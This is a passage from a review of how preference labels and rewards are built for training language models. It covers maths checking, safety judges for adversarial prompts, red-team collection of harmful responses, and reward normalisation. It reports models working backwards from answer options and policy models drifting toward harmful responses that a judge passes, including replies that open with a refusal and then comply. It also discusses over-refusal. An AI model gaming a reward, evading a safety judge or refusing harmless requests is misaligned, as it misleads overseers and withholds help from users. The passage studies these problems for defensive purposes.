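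Li and colleagues tried to fix this with the 3-point deduction. A perfect judge using their prompt could give the crossed-out sixes a 7 and a sound solution a 10. But their judge was gpt-3.5-turbo, which often failed to recognise correct mathematics without a reference, and the reference gives only the final answer, not the working. The 80.0% label accuracy on this route doesn't measure how often the judge found errors in the working.

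How often right answers come from faulty reasoning is also largely unknown. Gupta and Joshi give no rate for mathematics. The closest figure they cite comes from logic puzzles in which a model should find a general rule. One trained model instead listed the answer for each case on up to 74% of the hard puzzles, and the checker accepted these lists because it tested only the answers.

Aggarwal and colleagues gave models mathematics and engineering questions with and without answer options. Without the options, o3's score fell from 69.1% to 57.2% and Qwen3-235B's from 69.3% to 53.7%. In one example, Qwen3-235B had worked backwards from the options and couldn't solve the problem without them. Part of the drop may come from losing lucky guesses, but it also suggests that asking for a free-form answer stops models from working backwards from the options instead of deriving the answer properly.

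Another approach is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution as well as or instead of the final answer. But such a model can reward wording instead of logic. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 43% of the reward that a policy model had gained in training disappeared when researchers rephrased its responses. The training data can also be unreliable. About 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large set of human judgements on steps in mathematics solutions, are wrong.

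## How are adversarial prompts judged, and how reliable are safety judges?

An adversarial prompt is written to get a harmful response from a model. It has no reference answer, so the developer has to decide what the safety judge should check. Some judges check whether the response is harmful, some whether it refuses, and some whether it includes a warning. These questions can have different answers for the same response. In most recent tests, safety judges matched human labels on 80% to 95% of responses, but judges with similar accuracy can make opposite kinds of error.

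### How Li and colleagues found harmful responses

A developer could simply add harmful prompts to the preference data and label the responses as usual. Li and colleagues point out that this does little for prompts the policy model already refuses. They therefore looked for prompts on which it failed, a practice known as red teaming:

1. They took 14,000 prompts from BeaverTails, an open safety dataset, and had the policy model respond to them.
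2. They removed every response that contained a refusal keyword.
3. GPT-4 judged the remaining responses and marked about 1,000 as harmful.
4. The policy model wrote a harmless response to each of those 1,000 prompts. Its instructions were to address any immediate safety concern, explain the risks and add safe, related information.
5. The harmful response and the harmless one became a preference pair, with the harmless one as the winner.

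For example, if the policy model had explained how to read a flatmate's private messages, the winning response might warn that this invades her privacy and suggest talking to her instead.

The paper calls the fourth step a rewrite, but the printed instruction contains only the question, so the policy model apparently answers it from scratch. Li and colleagues describe no check on the new response. They assume that a model will respond safely once it knows the question is unsafe. This is probably true in most cases, although the same model had just failed on all of these prompts.

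About 1,000 pairs is a small addition to the 666,000 in the main dataset, but each targets a mistake the policy model made. The winning responses are all harmless, but the policy model also wrote all of them under an instruction to explain the risks, so the reward model could learn to reward the explanation itself.

The keyword filter takes little compute and greatly reduces the number of responses GPT-4 has to judge. However, a response can begin with a refusal and then give the user what they asked for, and the filter would remove it before GPT-4 could judge it. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports many such responses in one of its training runs.

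### Asking about a reminder instead of harm

GPT-4's instructions list 14 kinds of malicious question, from terrorism and child abuse to "Controversial topics, politics". GPT-4 has to decide whether the question is malicious and whether the answer gives a well-intentioned reminder. A case presumably counts as harmful if the question is malicious and the answer has no such reminder.

| Response to a question on the list | Has a reminder? | Is harmful? |
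|---|---|---|
| Explains how to read the flatmate's messages | No | Yes |
| Explains how to read them, but warns about privacy | Yes | Yes |
| Declines in one sentence | No | No |
| Sets out both sides of a political debate | No | No |

A judge that follows its own instructions would get only the first response right. It would accept the response that gives instructions with a warning, although those instructions are just as usable. It would reject the fair summary of a political debate, and also the short refusal if that got past the keyword filter. The new pair for the political question would then teach the reward model to prefer an answer that explains the risks of asking.

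The instructions also give "yes" two opposite meanings. The first question is whether the response "fails to provide" a reminder, and a later one is whether it provided one. GPT-4 probably followed the later wording, which is closer to where it answers, but any mix-up would reverse the verdict.

Even with clear wording, a missing warning is hard for a judge to detect. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) read a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts and concluded that the model was better at detecting what a response contained than what it left out. In one case, the model marked an English response safe although the response had no warning, then marked the Hindi translation unsafe for lacking one.

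Lee and colleagues send their judge two separate requests, one to decide whether the response meaningfully helps to cause harm to people, property or society, and the other to decide whether it declines or deflects.

### What an accuracy of 88% leaves open

Li and colleagues had people check a sample of GPT-4's verdicts, and this check put its accuracy at about 88%. They don't report the sample size or whether most errors were false acceptances (harmful responses marked safe) or false rejections (safe responses marked harmful).

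These details matter because only responses that GPT-4 marked as harmful went into the preference data. The table shows four hypothetical judges that each get 880 of 1,000 verdicts right.

| Harmful responses in the 1,000 | Harmful, marked harmful | Harmful, marked safe | Safe, marked harmful | Safe, marked safe | Share of flagged responses that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 120 | 0 | 800 | 100% |
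| 200 | 176 | 24 | 96 | 704 | 65% |
| 200 | 200 | 0 | 120 | 680 | 62.5% |
| 50 | 44 | 6 | 114 | 836 | 28% |

Accuracy is the same in every row, but the share of flagged responses that are really harmful ranges from 28% to 100%, depending on how common harm is and whether the judge errs by flagging safe responses or by missing harmful ones.

Li and colleagues don't say how many responses remained after the keyword filter. Suppose 3,000 remained and GPT-4 misjudged 12% of the harmful responses and 12% of the safe ones. Of the 1,000 responses it flagged, about 740 would be harmful and 260 safe. If 5,000 had remained, about 460 of the flagged responses would be harmful and 540 safe, so most of the new pairs would correct responses that were already safe.

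False rejections are more damaging than false acceptances in this design. Each false rejection creates a pair in which a cautious response is preferred to a harmless one, although the cautious response may sometimes be better. A false acceptance creates no pair, so the policy model only loses a training example. False acceptances are more damaging when the judge's verdict is the reward, because they then reward harmful responses.

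### Human rankings and a separate judge for refusals

Xu and colleagues relied much more on people. Their annotators rated two responses to each adversarial prompt against written safety guidelines and ranked them. If neither response met the guidelines, the annotators edited the better one until it did. A person therefore checked every winner. The researchers repeated the process with newer models and collected 244,232 pairs. They added an audit because the guidelines are subtle and partly subjective.

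The reward model trained on these pairs still made mistakes. For a prompt about little-known things that can kill a person instantly, it gave 0.37 to a response that went straight to a list of examples and −0.44 to one that explained how rare the dangers are and advised caution, although the researchers considered the second response better. They therefore added the safety classifier Llama Guard 2, which receives the safety guidelines and the conversation but judges only the last message. The pipeline compares the probabilities the classifier assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe" instead of having it generate one of them, which removes a source of random variation.

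Another judge looks for over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it looks risky. Xu and colleagues trained this judge, a small Llama 3 model, to recognise refusals. It receives only the response, so alarming wording in a harmless prompt, such as "How to kill the lights", can't skew its judgement. But it also can't tell a needless refusal from a proper one, so it works as an over-refusal judge only if the router sends it nothing but responses to harmless prompts.

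Refusals can be hard to recognise because some responses decline part of a request or answer it only vaguely. In Lee and colleagues' study, gpt-4o-mini was right on only 27% to 37% of the refusal cases where the main judge was uncertain, so the researchers left decisions about refusals to the main judge.

### Giving the judge different context for each task

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using one judge to detect both harmful compliance and over-refusal. Each training prompt is already labelled harmful or harmless. The judge decides whether the response answers the request, refuses it, or pivots to helping with a different, safer goal. A fixed rule turns this into a pass or a fail.

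| Request | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Answered | Refused or pivoted |
| Harmful | Refused or pivoted | Answered |

The judge receives different information depending on the task. For a single question, it gets only the prompt and the response. In a longer conversation, it also gets the earlier turns, because a message such as "Make it shorter" is unclear without them. If the prompt disguises a harmful request, the judge receives a plain statement of the intent. For tasks in which the model uses tools, it receives the earlier turns and a description of the unsafe action, such as sending private records to a stranger. Reflection AI found that giving the judge the intent made it more accurate on some kinds of disguised request.

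This judge measures behaviour, which is easier to recognise than harm. In Reflection AI's evaluation, a response that answers a harmful request in general terms but withholds the dangerous details counts as "answered" and fails. Reflection AI acknowledges that such a response may be safe and calls the rule conservative. Using the same rule in training would penalise some careful partial answers.

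The mix of prompts also affects what the judge rewards. Reflection AI used five harmful tasks for every harmless one, so a model that refused everything would pass about 83% of the tasks. It also removed tasks that the model handled reliably before this stage, for much the same reason that Li and colleagues removed refusals.

### How closely recent judges match people

The safety judge in *When Do Model Internals Help?* rarely made a mistake, while the grader in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* missed about half of the harmful cases. Other recent checks of safety judges found reliability between these two levels.

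Reflection AI checked its evaluation judge, which is similar in design to its training judge. Three people labelled each of 600 responses. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.6 on the detailed categories and 0.8 when refusals and pivots counted as one category. The judge matched the majority label on 91.5% of responses, also with an alpha of 0.8. It therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, so it is hard to tell whether a better judge would score higher.

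People agree much less on borderline cases. When two annotators labelled 200 responses for Lee and colleagues, their kappa was only 0.21. The researchers had deliberately included many responses on which automated judges disagreed, so the figure isn't typical. Still, the low agreement suggests that some of the remaining errors depend on whose judgement counts as correct.

Jev, which returns probabilities without writing text, confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses (11.2%) and confidently rejected no harmless ones. Lee and colleagues counted a verdict as confident if its probability was at least 93%. Two open safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, confidently passed 10.9% and 12.4% of the harmful responses when the researchers set the classifiers' thresholds to leave the same share of verdicts uncertain as Jev's.

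The judges also tended to miss the same responses. Of the 30 that Jev missed, Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 and WildGuard 16, whereas independent errors would have produced an overlap of about 3. A majority vote among such judges would therefore correct far fewer errors than if their errors were independent.

A common way to save money is to accept a cheap judge's confident verdicts and send only the uncertain cases to a stronger model. The stronger model can wrongly flag harmless responses, however. Among the responses on which Jev was uncertain, gpt-4o-mini flagged 7 of the 9 that people considered harmful, but also 58.1% of the harmless ones. A newer OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-sol, flagged 25.8% of the same harmless responses. Raising Jev's threshold to 99% would reduce the share of harmful responses it confidently accepts to 1.9%, but 63% of all responses would then go to the stronger model.

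### Differences between subjects, languages and judges

Vishnubhotla and colleagues studied judges' consistency without human labels. They gave six judges 56 responses on violence, crime and similar subjects, and 300 on regulated advice and automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score. Each judge assessed each response on six criteria, including whether it was safe, helpful or a refusal.

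On violence and crime, pairs of judges agreed on the safety of English responses 92.0% of the time on average, with an alpha of 0.60. On advice and decisions, they agreed 73.8% of the time and alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. Most of this disagreement may come from Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that such advice is unsuitable for a language model to give. For comparison, if five judges passed everything and a sixth failed everything, pairs would agree 67% of the time on average.

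Haiku seems to flag too much, but there are no human labels to check its verdicts against, and a developer with a strict policy on financial advice might prefer them. The judges also disagreed about whether the questions were safe. On advice and decisions, Llama 3.3 70B rated 81% of the questions safe, while Gemma 3 27B rated only 13% safe and put most of the others in a "dual-use" category. This disagreement is a concern for designs such as Tencent's, in which the judge must first decide whether the question is malicious.

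Agreement between the judges also depended on the criterion. For the responses on violence and crime, alpha was 0.90 on whether the response refused, 0.60 on whether it was safe and 0.03 on whether it was culturally sensitive. A refusal is usually clear from the wording, while cultural sensitivity can mean several things.

To test the judges' self-consistency, the researchers translated the responses into five languages and had a model write ten paraphrases of each response on advice and decisions. Across paraphrases, Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts agreed 77.9% of the time and Haiku's agreed 84.8%. The other four judges' verdicts agreed more than 97% of the time, largely because they marked nearly everything safe. Across languages, Haiku's verdicts on advice and decisions agreed 80.0% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini's always agreed.

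Some of the changed verdicts may be justified. The paraphrases included versions with stronger or weaker recommendations, and a confident recommendation to lend somebody money can be less safe than a cautious one. Google Translate could also have changed the meaning of some responses. Even so, developers of multilingual models shouldn't assume that a judge tested in English will apply the same standard in other languages.

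### Criteria written for each prompt

One way to reduce disagreement is to tell the judge exactly what would make a response to a particular prompt harmful. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, another paper from Tencent, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write safety criteria for 3,489 prompts, with an average of 4.5 criteria per prompt. The model based them on the relevant category from a list of 84 categories of harm, each with a definition and examples of dangerous and acceptable behaviour. Each criterion lists exemptions, such as a neutral explanation of a concept or general legal knowledge, to prevent false rejections. A response is unsafe if it meets at least one criterion and no exemption applies.

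For a prompt about inhaling gas from cream canisters, the criteria separate production steps, a positive description of the effects and advice on where to buy the canisters, so the verdict shows what was wrong with a response. Eight other questions, the same for every prompt, measure usefulness on a scale from 0 to 3. A bare refusal scores 1, so a model that is safe only because it refuses a lot will score badly on usefulness.

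People labelled 236 responses so that the researchers could compare three kinds of instruction. The figures are each judge's agreement with the human labels.

| Instruction | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.5-9B | Hy3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety instruction | 80.5% | 85.2% | 87.3% |
| Definition of the harm category | 82.6% | 84.8% | 86.9% |
| Criteria for the prompt | 89.4% | 90.3% | 95.3% |

Trained safety classifiers scored between 69.1% and 87.3%. The category definition made almost no difference, so the improvement seems to come from applying the policy to the prompt in advance rather than giving the judge more policy to read. These criteria work like a reference answer in mathematics, because part of the work is done before the judge sees a response.

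Judges also agreed with each other more often when given criteria for the specific prompt (93.3% to 94.8% of responses, depending on the pair) than when given the general instruction (80.0% to 91.3%). Li, Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the judge shifted the measured success rate of attacks by nearly 30 percentage points, so the choice of judge can matter a lot when criteria are vague.

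Hy3 wrote the criteria and was also the best judge, so it may have had an advantage in interpreting them. But the other two judges also improved, by about 9 and 5 points. Experts reviewed the criteria for 252 prompts and found all but one reasonable. The criteria could still omit a rare kind of harm, and every judge that follows them would then probably miss it.

### Safety labels that can be traced to rules

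Criteria explain a verdict, but the judge still decides how to apply them. Other methods, such as Rule-Based Rewards (Mu et al., 2024), divide the judgement into smaller decisions and combine these with a formula or a fixed rule. In Rule-Based Rewards, a language model estimates the probability that a response satisfies each written rule, and fitted weights combine these probabilities into a reward, according to *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026).

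Lyu and Rahmani use stored facts and fixed rules. For each prompt, a language model records the topic and answers five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user asks for step-by-step instructions or says that the request is for study. For each response, it records facts such as whether it refuses and whether it gives useful information. Eight rules then assign one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst:

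1. helpful compliance
2. justified refusal
3. partial compliance
4. unjustified refusal
5. harmful compliance

The response with the better verdict wins the pair. If the verdicts are equal, or no rule applies to one of the responses, the pair gets no label.

Suppose a student writes, "For my chemistry class, explain why bleach and ammonia produce a toxic gas." The topic is sensitive, but the purpose is study and the student doesn't ask for a method or steps. An informative answer then counts as helpful compliance and a refusal as unjustified, so the answer is preferred. If the model wrongly records that the student asked for steps, the answer counts as harmful compliance and the refusal as justified, which reverses the label. If the student leaves out the words "For my chemistry class", none of the rules applies and there is no label.

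Anyone who disagrees with a label can see which fact or rule produced it, and a program can recompute the label without calling the model again. Lyu and Rahmani also used a solver, a program that checks logical conditions, to show that two rules with different verdicts can never apply to the same response. Neither the recomputation nor the solver checks whether the recorded facts are right.

Six people annotated 200 prompts to test the facts that the model records about prompts. The model wrongly recorded a request for steps on 43 prompts and missed no actual requests. It wrongly recorded a study purpose on 36 prompts and missed one actual study purpose. A wrongly recorded request for steps can make the rules too strict, as in the chemistry example, while a wrongly recorded study purpose can make them too lenient. Nobody checked the facts about the responses this way.

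On eight of the 200 prompts, the model wrote a refusal or a message of support instead of a usable record, as though the user had approached it for help. All eight were among the 22 prompts that the dataset marked as harmful and related to self-harm. A labelling model can therefore fail most often on the prompts where a label matters most, and a developer who looks only at the overall failure rate of 4% won't notice.

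The stored facts also revealed an inconsistency that a verdict alone would hide. In an earlier version, the model recorded the facts about the prompt while reading each response, and in 291 of 481 pairs it described the same prompt differently for the two responses. Lyu and Rahmani then had it read each prompt once, without a response, which reversed 65 of the 465 labels they kept. Replacing the model that reads the prompts reversed another 40 to 46 labels, depending on the replacement. When the original model judged the responses directly, without the facts and rules, it reversed 93 of the 443 labels on which it gave a preference. The pairs have no human labels, so there is no way to tell which version was more accurate.

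### Testing a safety judge before training with it

A judge that performs well on stored responses may do worse once a policy model is learning from it, because the policy model can drift towards harmful responses that the judge passes. Lee and colleagues propose four checks:

1. Before training, fix the judge's question and choose the lowest confidence threshold at which its confident verdicts are at least 95% accurate. The researchers used 100 labelled responses for this.
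2. Measure the direction of the judge's errors on human-labelled responses, and find out whether other judges make the same errors.
3. Train a policy model with the judge and track the harmful responses that the judge confidently passes. Two other judges identify the harm, but they don't affect the reward.
4. Have people label a sample of responses from the end of training.

The third check should distinguish the share of harmful responses that the judge passes from the number it passes per 1,000 responses. Suppose a policy model gives 100 harmful responses in every 1,000 before training, and the judge passes 10 of them. After training, the model gives 20, and the judge passes 5. The share has risen from 10% to 25%, but the number has halved. Lee and colleagues treat a rising number as the sign that the policy model is exploiting the judge.

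By this measure, Jev was safe to use when its probability served directly as the reward. The share of responses to harmful prompts that were harmful but that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 such runs, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. In one run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. But when the researchers rounded the same probability to 0 or 1, the share rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. Rounding gave the policy model less to learn from, because in 92% of the groups of eight responses to a harmful prompt, all eight received the same reward and the algorithm couldn't favour any of them. The rise was statistically significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, which an overall figure would have hidden.

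The judge used to measure harm also matters, because a single judge can miss a problem. When WildGuard supplied the reward, Qwen3Guard's labels showed no change in the amount of harm WildGuard passed, but gpt-oss-120b's showed a rise in both runs, from 0.95% to 2.01% in one of them. Most of the responses behind the rise began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for, and Qwen3Guard rarely marked these unsafe.

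Of the responses that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard flagged, human annotators considered only 13.3% harmful, so Qwen3Guard's flags greatly overstated how many harmful responses Jev had passed. The annotators found 10 harmful responses among Jev's confident passes, and two of the strongest current judges, gpt-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one of them. However, the two annotators did not agree that any of the 10 was harmful, so most were probably borderline cases rather than obvious failures.

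Developers who train through an online service may have to accept updates to a commercial judge. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the second check and the threshold test after every update, and testing the new version in training. A replacement judge needs all four checks. When Jev was updated, judging all 4,324 stored responses again cost 14 cents. The two versions agreed on at least 98.2% of the cases in each dataset, and the new one confidently passed 29 harmful responses, compared with 30 for the old one. The researchers had set only one of the checks' pass marks, the 95% rule, in advance. They derived the others from the same experiments, so those still need testing on other judges and on policy models larger than the two small ones in this study.

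## How are labels from different judges combined in one training run?

The routes produce different kinds of label, with different error rates. Multiple-choice prompts mostly give pairs in which a right answer beats a wrong one, the general judge gives graded scores, and a successful red-team prompt gives a single pair of a harmful response and its harmless replacement. All of these labels train one policy model, so the developer has to decide how much each kind should count. Li and colleagues reduced every judgement to a win, a loss or a tie and trained one reward model on the result. Other developers keep separate reward models, or rescale each judge's scores before adding them.

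### One reward model for every route

When the general judge gives two responses 8 and 7.5, Li and colleagues store the same label as if it had given them 9 and 2. This puts all the routes in one format but discards the size of the difference. For each prompt, the reward model then minimises

loss = −(1 / C(k,2)) × the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Here k is the number of responses to the prompt, C(k,2) = k(k − 1)/2 is the number of possible pairs, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns a difference in scores into a probability. The sum leaves out tied pairs, so it doesn't push their scores apart or pull them together. Two wrong answers can therefore end up with very different scores, for instance because the reward model learned from other prompts to score detailed answers higher.

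The reward model overfitted when Li and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, so they kept the responses to one prompt in the same batch. This also saves computing time. With five responses, the reward model scores each one once and reuses the scores for all ten pairs, so it does 5 calculations instead of 20.

They also clipped every score to between −10 and 10, both when training the reward model and in reinforcement learning. A score difference of 5 already gives the higher-scoring response a 99.3% probability of being preferred, so the limit hardly restricts how the reward model ranks responses. It mainly stops one extreme score from dominating a reinforcement learning update.

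Even after clipping, scores from different routes are not on a common scale, because the loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding 3 points to the score of every response to a mathematics problem would leave the loss unchanged, provided the scores stayed within the clipping limits. A score of 4 therefore need not mean the same thing for a mathematics problem as for an essay.

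The routes' error rates also affect the scale of the reward model's scores. If 82% of a route's labels are right and the errors are random, the loss is lowest when the better response scores about 1.5 points above the worse one. If 57% are right, the loss is lowest at a difference of about 0.3. A noisy route therefore gives the policy model a weaker signal, even if nobody assigns it a lower weight. This doesn't protect against errors that follow a pattern, such as a preference for long answers, because the reward model can learn the pattern.

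### How much each prompt counts

A multiple-choice question with five responses has at most ten labelled pairs. A red-team prompt has two responses, so it has only one pair. If the formula uses k = 2 for the red-team prompt, the weights are as follows.

| Prompt | Labelled pairs | Weight of each pair | Weight of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question, five responses, no ties | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
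| Multiple choice, four or five right | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Multiple choice, two right | 7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Multiple choice, one right | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Multiple choice, none right | 0 | – | 0 |
| Red-team prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One red-team pair counts as much as ten multiple-choice pairs. The 1,000 red-team pairs would make up about 0.5% of the possible pairs but at least 5% of the total weight. Labelling mistakes carry the same extra weight, so a safe response that GPT-4 wrongly flagged as harmful would hurt training as much as ten wrong multiple-choice labels. Hard multiple-choice questions count least, because most of their pairs are ties.

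Li and colleagues don't explain how they applied the formula to red-team prompts, and the method strongly affects how much weight those prompts get. If their program divided by 10 for every prompt, all pairs would count equally and the red-team pairs would supply only about 0.5% of the weight. The printed formula, taken literally, averages the labelled pairs instead of summing them as the version above does, and then divides by C(k,2). The red-team prompts would then supply more than a third of the weight.

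The reward model fit the mixed labels without difficulty. It agreed with 85.72% of held-out labels at best, compared with 85.03% for the model trained only on the general judge's labels. Both figures measure agreement with AI labels, some of which were wrong.

### Separate reward models with pass-or-fail conditions

Xu and colleagues object to giving every prompt the same weighted sum of rewards. Their example is 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness, which may suit ordinary prompts but not dangerous ones. If working instructions for reading a flatmate's messages score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and a refusal scores 0.2 and 1, these weights give the instructions a total of 0.81 and the refusal only 0.28.

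Their pipeline therefore scores each prompt with only one of its three reward models, for helpfulness, engagement or safety. To make scores comparable between prompts, it compares each response with a baseline response to the same prompt, such as a stored good answer or one from the starting model:

calibrated reward = σ(r(response) − r(baseline))

The result lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that the response is better than the baseline. A raw score of 12 against a baseline of 11 becomes 0.73, while a raw score of 2 against a baseline of −1 becomes 0.95 because it exceeds its baseline by more.

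The other judges act as constraints. A response that passes all the judges for its task keeps its calibrated reward, and a response that fails any of them gets 0. The table uses invented rewards for the haircut problem to compare this method with adding a bonus of 0.5 for a correct answer.

| Response | Calibrated reward | With a bonus of 0.5 if correct | With correctness as a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
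| A: $28.75, with working | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| B: $28.75 alone | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C: $3.75 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| D: $40, with a long explanation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

With the bonus, D's wrong answer still gets a higher reward than B's right one. A bonus of 1 would prevent this, because no calibrated reward exceeds 1. But the policy model could still increase its reward on a problem it couldn't solve by making its wrong answers look better. The constraint prevents this by giving wrong answers no reward, however good they look.

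The constraint can penalize correct answers. A correct answer that the checker wrongly rejects gets 0 whatever its other merits. Training can also discourage a correct answer that passes, because one of the three training algorithms Xu and colleagues tested subtracts the batch's average reward. If these four responses were the whole batch, the average would be 0.25, and training would make B slightly less likely even though it is correct.

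Another of their algorithms turns the results back into preference pairs by matching the highest-scoring response that passed with the lowest-scoring one that failed. Here that gives A over C. D, the wrong answer that the reward model scores too highly, is never the rejected response, so the pair does nothing to correct that mistake.

Each task also has its own training settings. For mathematics, code and exact instructions, where the judges are precise and finding a right answer takes exploration, the policy model writes more responses per prompt and is allowed to drift further from the starting model. For general chat, it writes fewer responses and must stay closer to the starting model. The pipeline calculates an update for each task, multiplies it by a task weight and adds the results. No prompt receives a blend of conflicting rewards, but the developer still has to choose the task weights,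 and the updates to the shared model can conflict.

### How far apart should a right and a wrong response be?

NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B on stored pairs without using a reward model for reinforcement learning. It began with direct preference optimisation on 160,000 pairs. Where there was no answer key or checking program, it kept only pairs whose winning response its reward model rated as good. Filtering these pairs makes sense because the winner of a comparison may only be the less bad of two poor responses, whereas a winner chosen by an answer key is at least correct.

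Direct preference optimisation keeps widening the gap between winner and loser, even if the loser is nearly as good. NVIDIA found that this made the policy model "unlearn" good responses. It then trained on 300,000 pairs, in three rounds, with a method that aims for a particular gap. The gap in the policy model is

a = β × [log(π(winner) / π₀(winner)) − log(π(loser) / π₀(loser))]

where π is the probability that the policy model gives to a response, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β is a scaling constant. The target, b, is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses. The main part of the loss is lowest when a = b. If the winner scores only 0.4 points higher, training aims for a modest preference, equivalent to a probability of 60%.

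The right target is less clear when the winner comes from an answer key, which only separates right from wrong. NVIDIA describes no separate rule for these pairs. If the reward model scored the wrong $40 answer one point above the correct but bare $28.75, the target would be −1, and training would favour the wrong answer despite the correct label.

A fixed positive gap would avoid this, and its size could be based on how reliable the labels are. If a share p of them is right, the matching gap is log(p / (1 − p)), or about 1.4 for 80% reliability, 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. However, a sound solution with a slip in the last line would get the same gap as nonsense. Both answers are useless to someone who needs the right total, but a large gap also makes the model less likely to produce the sound steps.

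### Scales when judges score during training

Pipelines that score responses during training also mix kinds of reward. *GLM-4.5* (2025) combines rules, a reward model trained on human preferences, and feedback from other models. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a mathematics answer gets a reward of 1 or 0, while code gets the fraction of tests it passes. *Omni-Thinker* (2025) uses rules for mathematics, code and factual questions, and a judge that compares creative writing with a reference text. It leaves a response out of the update if no judge returned a valid reward, so that a judging failure does not count against the response.

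If each prompt has only one judge, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, removes most differences in scale between judges. It subtracts the average reward of the responses to a prompt from each reward and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying a judge's scores by ten changes nothing. However, the division also enlarges trivial differences, so four essays scoring 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.52 have the same effect on training as two wrong and two right mathematics answers.

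Other algorithms don't rescale each prompt's rewards this way, so the developer has to. In runs that mixed a mathematics verifier with a chat reward model, *Where and What to Reward?* divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's 0 or 1. The comparison with a fixed response in *Step 3.5 Flash* already gives a score between 0 and 1, as does Meta's calibrated reward.

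The number of responses of each kind also acts as a weight. StepFun samples 16 responses for each of 256 reasoning prompts and 8 for each of 512 preference prompts, so each kind contributes 4,096 responses. It also trains specialist models separately and then trains one model on examples they generated, so some of the judges don't have to be combined in one training run.

### Several rewards for one response

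Scale is a bigger problem when one response gets several rewards. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu et al., 2026) shows that adding raw rewards under GRPO implicitly weights each one by its standard deviation. If correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a reward model's score has one of 5, the score counts ten times as much as correctness.

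*FLOORA* (2026), a paper on a language model for architectural design, reports that without normalisation the reward model's score grew much larger than the checkable rewards, and the designs did substantially worse on geometry and function. *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025) combines a judge's scores for each step with an exact-match reward for the final answer, and reports that training was severely unstable until the two were normalised together.

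Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalising each reward separately before adding them. Suppose two responses are scored for correctness and format, and the first earns neither reward. GRPO gives the pair values of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second response earns one reward or both, because it normalises only the total. GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the second response earns both, so earning both rewards has a larger effect than earning one. It then rescales the values across the whole batch.

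The method also helped with image generation in *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), where the rewards were a 0-or-1 checklist of what the picture should contain and a preference score. Training on either reward alone made the other worse, but training on both with separate normalisation improved the checklist reward by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%.

Even with separate normalisation, a single false acceptance could dominate the update. If only one of 16 responses is marked right, that response accounts for half of the total push on the policy model. Bai and colleagues reduce the effect of such outliers by compressing large differences between neighbouring scores.

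They also correct for rewards that overlap, such as a checklist and a reward model that both favour complete answers. For two equally spread rewards with correlation ρ, however, the correction only divides their total by √(1 + ρ). This changes the task's weight but not the ranking of its responses. A correlation of 0.6 lowers the weight by about a fifth, and −0.6 raises it by more than half. With three rewards, as in their writing task, the correction can also change the ranking.

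In a test on a small model, adding the two corrections to separate normalisation raised a score for following exact instructions from 78.56 to 83.55 but lowered a creative writing score from 24.0 to 21.5. The creative writing score had been 30.1 before reinforcement learning. The full-size model improved at creative writing, but without a comparison run using separate normalisation alone, it isn't clear how much the corrections contributed.

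### Priorities between judges

Normalised rewards count equally by default, even if one matters far more. Liu and colleagues found that training often favours the easier reward even when the more important one has a larger weight. They instead grant the easier reward only if the harder one reaches a threshold, which is close to the constraints that Xu and colleagues used.

Bai and colleagues use a softer rule for writing. If a response scores below 0.5 on its checklist, its reward-model score can't exceed its checklist score. For example, an essay that scores 0.3 on the checklist and 0.9 from the reward model would have its reward-model score cut to 0.3.

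A pipeline can also keep right answers above wrong ones while ranking the responses within each group. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) confines the reward model's scores to one range for responses that the checker accepts and a lower range for those it rejects. Unlike the Tencent labels, this lets training distinguish between two wrong answers. A right answer that the checker wrongly rejects stays in the lower group but can rank above the others there. However, the reward model may rank wrong answers by their style.

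*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies a similar idea to software agents by comparing each attempt only with others that had the same task and outcome. It also shrinks scores close to the group's average, so small differences in preference don't become large differences in reward. An attempt with no others to compare it with gets no extra reward.

The best weights may also change during training. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge with four rewards. It learned the required format within about 50 steps, while its correctness kept improving. Their method raises the weight of any reward whose average is below a target and lowers the weight of those above it. For a policy model trained on several routes, this could give the most weight to the least reliable judge if that judge's reward stayed low because it kept rejecting right answers.

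## Do models trained on routed labels turn out better?

In most published comparisons, routing produced a better model than using a single general judge did, but the benefit varied greatly. It was largest where training with the single judge damaged the model, as in the Tencent and Meta experiments. Where the general judge was a strong modern reward model, routing made little difference to mathematics scores and may have made chat performance slightly worse.

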